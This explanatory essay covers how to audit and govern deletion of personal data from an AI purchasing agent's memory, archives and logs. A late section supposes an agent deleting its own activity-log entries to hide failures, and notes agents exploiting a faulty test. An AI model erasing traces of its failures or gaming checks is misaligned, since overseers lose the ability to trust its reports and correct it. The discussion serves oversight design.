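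Suppose the manufacturer hires an auditor to check how its purchasing agent erases personal details from emails. The auditor can combine these ideas into one procedure.

1. **List the copies.** For each email, the auditor lists the text, its embedding, every summary and supplier profile that drew on it, caches, history files, logs, back-ups, and anything the agent sent to other systems.
2. **Plant test records.** The auditor invents 50 sales representatives and sends the agent an email from each. Every email contains a random code and the weekday on which its sender is away for medical treatment. The auditor then waits for the agent to write its usual summaries, and checks which copies contain the details.
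3. **Request deletion.** The requests go through the ordinary channel, and the staff who handle them don't know that they are a test. The auditor leaves another ten planted emails undeleted as a control.
4. **Ask questions.** Direct questions ask for the code or the day of the treatment. Indirect ones ask what the agent knows about the person, or which day would be best for a call.
5. **Inspect the stores and back-ups.** The auditor searches the files and databases for the codes, names and weekdays on the day after the deletion. A second search follows 31 days later, when the company should have overwritten every back-up made before the deletion.
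6. **Restore a back-up and repeat.** Within the first 30 days, the company restores an old back-up on a separate machine and reapplies its list of erasures. The auditor lets the agent write new summaries there, then asks the same questions and searches the files again.

The inventory is the hardest part to check, because nobody searches for a copy that isn't on the list. Mila and Mozilla's Agent Memory System Card gives developers a standard form for documenting an agent's memory. According to WebWire, the card covers what a system remembers, how information enters and leaves the system, where the data is stored, and what users can view, edit and delete. Their companion test, HEAMS, measures user control, privacy and security alongside performance. So far, both deal with agents that remember one person, but the purchasing agent's store contains facts about hundreds of people.

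A provider may also keep copies outside the user's system. TIME reports that Muse is instructed to remove names from the lessons it learns and then share those lessons, and Meta confirmed that it uses de-identified lessons to improve the product. The inventory should include these lessons even if the law treats them as anonymous, because someone has to check that they are anonymous.

Checking the copies before the deletion prevents a false pass. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the agent could reveal only about a fifth of the codes from its summaries even when nobody had deleted anything, probably because most summaries left them out. If the test had used only codes, the deletion would have seemed to remove many that the summaries never contained. Summaries are more likely to keep an ordinary fact, such as a day of the week, but an agent can guess a weekday.

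Choosing the days at random solves this problem. Whatever day the agent guesses, it has a one-in-five chance of being right, so an agent that has truly forgotten should name about 10 of the 50 days correctly. It would get 20 or more right by luck only about once in 1,000 audits. But one surviving summary would raise the expected number of correct answers only from 10 to 10.8, so this test can detect widespread failures but not isolated ones, which the auditor needs the codes and the file search to find.

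The way an auditor asks also affects the result. Before any deletion, Chen and colleagues recovered 47% of the codes from Gemma's raw messages when the search returned one entry per question, and about 90% when it returned six. An auditor should therefore have the search return as many entries as the system allows. A refusal to answer is no evidence that the record is gone. GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code when the researchers told it to dump its memory in a fake developer mode, but they recovered about 70% of the codes from its raw messages with other questions.

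An auditor who only questions an agent can miss information that a forensic tool could recover from the device. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes ORISA, a tool from Georgia Tech that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps running on a phone. In one experiment, ORISA recovered 26 facts that a user had shared earlier, while the original AI session could reach only 14, so an auditor who only questioned the AI would have missed at least 12. The tool needs forensic access to the phone's data, and the experiment doesn't show that the same method could recover deleted chats from a cloud service.

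Some users can do part of the inspection themselves. Muse lets them browse and export its files, so someone who has told it to forget a fact could export a copy the next day and search it for that fact. The search would miss a paraphrase, and the exported files probably don't include Meta's back-ups.

### How many deletions should an auditor check?

Suppose each email has five copies, and the software removes each copy 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then removes all five in about 77% of requests (0.95⁵) and leaves at least one copy behind in the other 23% or so. To lower that to 1%, the software would have to remove each copy 99.8% of the time.

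The 23% figure assumes that failures are independent. If a crash always stopped the whole job, so that either all five copies were deleted or none were, only 5% of requests would leave any copies behind. If no request had more than one failure, the share would be 25%. A company with a high failure rate should find out whether it has one fault or several before it tries to fix anything.

The auditor also has to decide how many requests to check. If a share r of deletions fail, and a check detects a failed deletion with probability d, then

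chance of missing every failure in n checks = (1 − d × r)ⁿ

If 1% of deletions fail and the checks catch every failure, an auditor who examines 300 random deletions has a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. So 300 clean results are reasonable evidence that fewer than one deletion in 100 fails. To support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean results.

If each check detects only half of the failures, the chance that 300 checks miss them all rises to 22%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to bring it back to 5%. Improving the checks can take less work than running more of them.

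Few companies have 300 real requests to examine. In the European regulators' survey, about 70% of organizations received fewer than ten a year, so they would need more than 30 years to collect that many. Planted records let the auditor run all 300 tests in a week, although they may be tidier than real emails and so easier to delete.

Random checks can also miss a fault that occurs only in unusual circumstances. If one request in 300 arrives while the company is restoring a back-up, a random sample of 300 requests has a 37% chance of including none of them. The auditor should test such cases on purpose.

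### What nobody can prove from outside

A dishonest operator could pass every test that relies on questioning the agent by moving the emails to a disk the agent can't read instead of erasing them. The agent would answer exactly as it would after a real erasure. Inspecting the files would reveal the deception only if the auditor found the disk.

The cryptographers Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Vasudevan gave a precise account of what the auditor is trying to establish in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). They compare two versions of events. In one, a person gives data to a company and later has it deleted. In the other, the person never contacts the company at all. The company complies if

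(S, V) with deletion ≈ (S, V) without contact

S is everything left in the company's systems at the end, V is everything other people have seen in their dealings with the company, and ≈ means that no practical test could tell the two versions apart.

An auditor who can only question the agent doesn't see S, so they can't confirm that the company meets the definition. They can only find evidence that it doesn't, such as the agent repeating a planted code. Chen and colleagues' codes have about 5.6 billion possible values, so a correct guess is practically impossible.

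An auditor with access to the systems can get a better answer by running two copies of the agent, one that receives the planted emails and deletes them and one that never receives them, and comparing their files and answers. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the auditor has to repeat the comparison several times to tell which differences come from the emails.

The definition is also stricter than most deletion laws. Suppose the purchasing agent had already told the warehouse not to call a sales representative on Thursdays. Even if the company erased his email and every derived copy, it would not meet the definition, because V includes what the warehouse heard. Garg and colleagues also offer a conditional version for companies that pass data to others, which requires the recipients to delete it too. Even so, an agent that acts on what it remembers will often reveal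 something about a person before that person requests deletion.

Verification is harder still if the manufacturer has fine-tuned a model on the emails. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove from a model's final weights that it has unlearned data, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

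The argument depends on the averaging in each training step. The software takes a small batch of examples, works out how far each one would move a weight, and applies the average. Three examples that would move the weight by 2, 4 and 6 therefore have the same effect as three that would move it by 3, 4 and 5. An operator could look for a batch without the deleted email that has nearly the same effect on all the weights as the batch that contained it. By replacing every batch that contained the email, the operator could produce a false training log in which the email never appears.

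An operator could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have removed the email, and handing over the weights wouldn't prove that an honest operator had removed it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the operator ran a particular unlearning procedure designed for outside inspection. The auditor would have to observe the procedure or examine trustworthy evidence that it ran.

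Forging a training history may be harder than they suggest. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that no other batch could reproduce the weights exactly at the training steps they examined, and that small errors grew as training went on. Their method requires copies of the weights saved during training, so an auditor can use it only if the operator kept them.

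### How to log a deletion without keeping the record

Under the strict definition, even a log entry recording the deletion would count as a failure, since a person who never contacted the company would not appear in its log. But the manufacturer needs a log to repeat its erasures after restoring a backup and to show a regulator what it did. The log therefore has to contain as little as possible.

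A useful entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record number | A random number that the software assigned when it first stored the email |
| Type | Supplier email |
| Request received | 1 March 2027, 09:14 |
| Copies removed | Text, embedding, two summaries and one cache entry, each with a time |
| Method | Key destruction, then rebuilding of the summaries |
| Check | No copy found on 2 March or 1 April |

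The entry contains no name and no text from the email. It also has no space for comments, because a clerk might write "he doesn't want his illness on file" and so put the erased fact in the log. The person's request does contain a name, so the company should store it separately, where the agent can't read it, and delete it once nobody can challenge the reply.

The random number is enough to repeat an erasure after a back-up is restored, because the back-up contains the email under the same number. The number won't identify a copy that someone pasted into another file, so an engineer may want to log a hash of the email as well. A hash is a short string that a one-way function computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, so the software could recognize the email if it reappeared.

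Anyone can run a one-way function on a list of guesses and look for a match, even though the function can't be reversed. Suppose the deleted record says only that a certain employee has a certain illness. With 250 employees and 1,000 common illnesses, there are 250,000 possible sentences in that format. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second would try them all in a fortieth of a second, and the matching one would reveal the record. At the same speed, it could try all 5.6 billion of Chen and colleagues' codes in about nine minutes. A long email is much harder to guess, unless it follows a template in which only a name and a date change.

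Adding a random number to the text before hashing doesn't help if the log also contains that number, since whoever reads the log can add it to each guess. A keyed hash is safer because it mixes the text with a secret key that the company stores elsewhere, and nobody can test a guess without the key. The company can still test guesses, so it should treat the keyed hash as personal data and destroy the key when it no longer needs to look for copies.

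Hashing helps protect the log itself. Each new entry can include a hash of the entry before it, which links the entries in a chain. If the company gives the latest hash to its auditor every week, nobody can later change or remove an old entry without breaking the chain. Any personal detail that gets into an entry is therefore stuck there too. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. For example, a program that records a deletion before carrying it out will log a success even if the deletion then fails.

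## Who should decide what an agent forgets?

A reliable log shows what a company deleted and when, but not whether it had a good reason. Suppose one of the manufacturer's engineers approved the wrong valve specification, a valve later failed, and an injured worker is about to sue. The approval is in the purchasing agent's trajectory, and the manufacturer decides how long the agent keeps trajectories. The manufacturer could destroy this evidence against itself and describe the deletion as routine.

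### Arthur Andersen and the Enron papers

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy trader that collapsed in 2001. Under Andersen's retention policy, staff had to keep the papers that supported the final audit opinion and destroy drafts and notes once the audit was over. There was an exception: "in cases of threatened litigation, no related information will be destroyed." Staff had widely ignored the policy, according to the Department of Justice's *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, the government's brief to the Supreme Court. That changed in the autumn of 2001:

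- **28 August:** The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, opened an informal inquiry into Enron.
- **9 October:** Nancy Temple, one of Andersen's lawyers, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".
- **10 October:** Michael Odom, a partner, urged staff to follow the policy. If they destroyed something under it the day before a lawsuit, he told them, it would be "gone and irretrievable".
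- **12 October:** Temple registered the Enron matter in the firm's computer system as a government investigation. Minutes later, she suggested that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy.
- **23 October:** David Duncan, who led the team and knew that the SEC had asked Enron for documents, ordered everyone to comply.
- **9 November:** The day after the SEC served a subpoena on Andersen, Duncan's assistant told the team to stop shredding.

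Besides paper, staff deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, at least three times the usual amount.

Andersen's own rule required it to stop the destruction by 12 October at the latest, four weeks before it did. The legal deadline is less clear. The Department of Justice argued that earlier rulings already barred companies from destroying evidence even if no subpoena had arrived. But Hasnas argues in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that such destruction was not yet a crime in itself, so prosecutors had to charge Andersen with corruptly persuading its staff to do it. In his reading, the conviction rested on Temple's advice to change a draft memo, not on the shredding.

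A jury convicted Andersen in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The Court accepted that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy, even one designed to keep information from the government, but it did not rule that Andersen had behaved properly. By then, the firm had shrunk from more than 28,000 employees to about 200.

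Congress had already changed the law in July 2002. The new offense carries up to 20 years in prison for knowingly destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation (U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, 2011). It covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so the investigation need not have begun. A manager who shortened an agent's expiry period to get rid of evidence would probably be guilty, even though software did the deleting.

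### Google's disappearing chats

Andersen revived a deletion policy that its staff had ignored, whereas Google's was already running. Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee had turned history on. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* describes a 2025 motion in which several US states traced this default to a 2008 company memo. The memo mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters", and the states allege that Google wanted to keep chats out of future lawsuits.

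Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store in August 2020. From then at the latest, Google had a duty to preserve relevant messages. It told several hundred employees to keep evidence, but let each employee decide whether to turn on history for each chat.

In March 2023, Judge James Donato accepted that Google had been free to choose any retention period for its chats before the lawsuits, but he objected to its conduct after they began. He found that Google had intended to keep chats out of the case and ordered it to pay the other side's costs in the dispute over them. Jurors were told they could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google, and they decided for Epic that December. A 2024 order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) repeats the finding that Google "willfully failed to preserve" relevant communications.

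Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the US government's case over Google's search business, also wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no penalty for this because a penalty would not have changed his ruling that the company had broken antitrust law.

Letting a jury assume the worst is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a record would cost a company $10 million in damages. If the company destroys the record and the court finds out, it pays the same $10 million plus a $1 million penalty. If the court doesn't find out, it pays nothing. With d as the chance of discovery, destruction pays whenever

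d × 11 < 10

which is true for any d below about 91%. The threat of prison makes a larger difference, because it falls on the people who would have to give the order.

### How archivists authorize destruction

Officials in US federal agencies also have records they would like to lose, but they may not simply destroy them. They need a records schedule, a document that lists classes of records and fixes how long the agency must keep each one. The National Archives' *NARA Appraisal and Approval* describes how an agency gets one:

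1. The agency describes a class of records and proposes either a retention period followed by destruction, or permanent preservation.
2. An archivist, called the appraiser, reviews the proposal and may meet the agency's staff and look at sample records. The appraiser considers whether the records have historical value and whether the period is long enough to protect people's legal rights.
3. The agency makes any agreed changes, and the appraiser explains in a report why the result is appropriate.
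4. If the schedule would allow the destruction of a class that had no schedule before, or shorten an existing period, the public has 45 days to comment.
5. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, approves the schedule.

This usually takes up to six months for a simple schedule and can take more than a year for a complex one. The National Archives keeps the file on each decision permanently, so the reasons for allowing destruction outlast the records.

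The government keeps an estimated 3% or so of its records forever, according to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020). Until a class of records has a retention schedule, the agency must treat it as permanent. A lawsuit or a pending freedom-of-information request overrides any schedule, as the Archivist explained in *Further Insight into NARA’s Records Scheduling Process* (2019). Public comments have sometimes led to longer retention or permanent preservation.

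The main protection comes from setting one retention period for a whole class of records, usually before anyone knows which of them will be embarrassing. If the manufacturer had to set one period for all engineering approvals, it could not single out the approval of the wrong valve for early deletion.

Agencies still break the rules. The National Archives' *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records* lists confirmed cases. In one, a land office employee discarded 25 years of land-use permits to make space. In another, technical staff at a health research agency deleted emails after 60 days. The National Archives learns of such cases from agencies, journalists and the public, so it may miss a well-hidden one. The Archivist is also not fully independent of the government whose records are at stake, because the president can dismiss the Archivist and did so in February 2025.

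New guidance for AI leaves agencies more discretion. The National Archives issued it on 21 August 2026 (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Under the *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an agency can destroy AI material that counts as a federal record only under a schedule, but the agency decides what counts. A log of an employee's questions to an AI system is probably not a record if it serves only as a personal reminder, though it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation.

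An agency that never investigates could therefore let a revealing log disappear. The guidance mainly covers people who ask an AI system for research, summaries or drafts, and the National Archives may add to it as new uses appear. For an agent that places orders by itself, treating the log as a record only once there is an investigation would be a serious weakness.

### Who knows enough, and who has something to hide?

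At least five parties could decide what the purchasing agent forgets.

| Party | What it knows | Its interest | Typical abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as a buyer who works with the agent | Which notes are wrong or unhelpful today | A useful agent and some privacy | Deleting an instruction that led to a costly mistake |
| Operator, here the manufacturer | The business, its systems and the lawsuits it expects | Low costs and little liability | Destroying evidence under a routine policy, or hoarding data |
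| People mentioned in the records | Whether a record about them is true, and how it hurts them | Privacy and a good name | Getting a justified warning removed |
| Regulator | The law and abuses elsewhere, but little about any one record | Compliance and easy investigations | Demanding that companies keep far too much |
| The agent | What it retrieves, how often, and how the tasks turned out | None of its own, perhaps, but its training may reward apparent success | Removing traces of failure |

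The operator knows the most and also has the strongest motive to destroy evidence. But even the operator may not know everything. The law firm Jones Walker points out that a vendor's terms may leave it unable to retrieve an AI system's prompts, outputs or logs. A regulator has no stake in the faulty valves, but it can't read every note in every company's store.

Two parties may also want the same record erased. If the engineer who approved the wrong valve asks the manufacturer to erase his messages, the manufacturer may gladly agree and could then present the destruction of evidence as respect for his privacy. A third party should check whether a legal claim requires the messages.

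No single party is a good choice for every decision, so who decides should depend on how easily the decision can be undone. A user or the agent can safely lower a note's rank or withdraw it from use if a copy survives. Permanent destruction should require either a valid erasure request or a schedule that the operator proposes and an independent party approves. For a company, that party could be an outside auditor. Anyone with a plausible legal claim should be able to have the deletion suspended.

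This would take less work than it seems, because the auditor would approve types of record rather than individual notes. If the agent writes 300 notes a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, reviewing every note takes two and a half hours a day. The manufacturer's schedule has eight types of record, which the auditor could review in a few meetings.

### What should the agent be allowed to delete?

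The volume of notes is one reason to let the agent tidy its own working memory. Another is that the agent's software records which notes each task used and how the task ended, information that no outsider gets as quickly. Federal officials are similarly free to throw away rough notes without a records schedule.

However, those notes must be ones that nobody circulated or relied on to make a decision. The agent relied on its note about the supplier when it rejected quotes. A sensible rule would let the agent drop any note from its working memory, while the software archives every note that was in view when the agent acted outside the company. The archive would also protect against bad judgment, which made deletion harmful in one of Xiong and colleagues' tests.

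The activity log is different because the operator needs its record of what the agent did, and which notes it had in view, to find the trajectories that a faulty lesson affected. An agent that can delete entries could remove that evidence without intending to deceive, for instance to free up space when the log of failed payments is the largest file. An agent rewarded in training for passing checks might also learn that a missing entry causes less trouble than a bad one. Many of Vaid's agents exploited a faulty test, which shows that pressure to pass can lead to cheating, but he did not test whether agents delete logs.

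American law provides a further reason, because its penalties for destroying evidence depend largely on what a person knew or intended. If an agent deletes a damaging record as clutter, the operator benefits even though perhaps nobody intended to destroy evidence. An operator might therefore prefer an agent that deletes more than it should.

The software that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The log can also include the agent's own description of what it did, but that description can't replace the software's record.

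### A memory that forgets and an archive that remembers

A common compromise is to give the agent a working memory and a sealed archive that it can't search. Records move from the working memory to the archive when they are outdated or no longer useful. The purchasing agent could then start ordering from the supplier again, and an investigator could still find out who approved the wrong valve.

A thief who gets into an archive may also find everything the company wanted its agent to forget, and the expected damage grows with the retention period. Suppose the manufacturer archives 100,000 records a year and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody copies the whole archive. If it keeps records for six years, the archive holds 600,000 and the expected loss is 6,000 records a year, which rises to 30,000 a year if it keeps them for 30 years.

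An archive can also fail when somebody needs it. In December, the National Archives (2025) acknowledged a small federal agency's report that it had lost records in an outage of FOIAXpress, software for managing freedom-of-information requests.

A subpoena can also reach a sealed archive, as easily as it reached Andersen's files, and the order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations covered chats that users thought were gone. A court's access to the archive is useful when the records prove misconduct, and they may also clear the company. But people who know that a system keeps everything may take sensitive conversations elsewhere. In November 2025 the National Archives (2025) asked the Justice Department about a congressman's allegation that one of its officials had conducted government business on apps that delete messages automatically. At the manufacturer, a buyer could phone a supplier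 instead of letting the agent negotiate, and the archive would then lack the most important part of the negotiation.

The operator may also change its mind. In a few years, a manager could give the agent access to the archive, thinking that a better model might find savings in the old trajectories. The agent would then see the retired bans again. Choi and colleagues found that a new model can take on its predecessor's habits by reading the predecessor's history, so even a replacement model might start acting on the bans.

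Dividing the archive's key makes this harder. The key could be split into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, with the manufacturer, the auditor and a trustee for the staff holding one each. No holder could then read the archive alone, and if one deleted its share, the other two could still open it. Splitting the key in half between the manufacturer and the auditor would also stop either from opening the archive alone, but either could make the whole archive unreadable by deleting its half. The three-share method fails if two holders collude or if anyone keeps a copy of the full key after using it.

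The right to erasure applies to the archive too, and a record shouldn't be kept just because an investigator might want it someday. The archive therefore needs its own retention schedule and a separate key for each record. To erase a sales representative's email about his illness, two of the three holders would have to delete their shares of its key. This would also destroy any evidence in the email, so they should first check whether anyone's claim depends on it.
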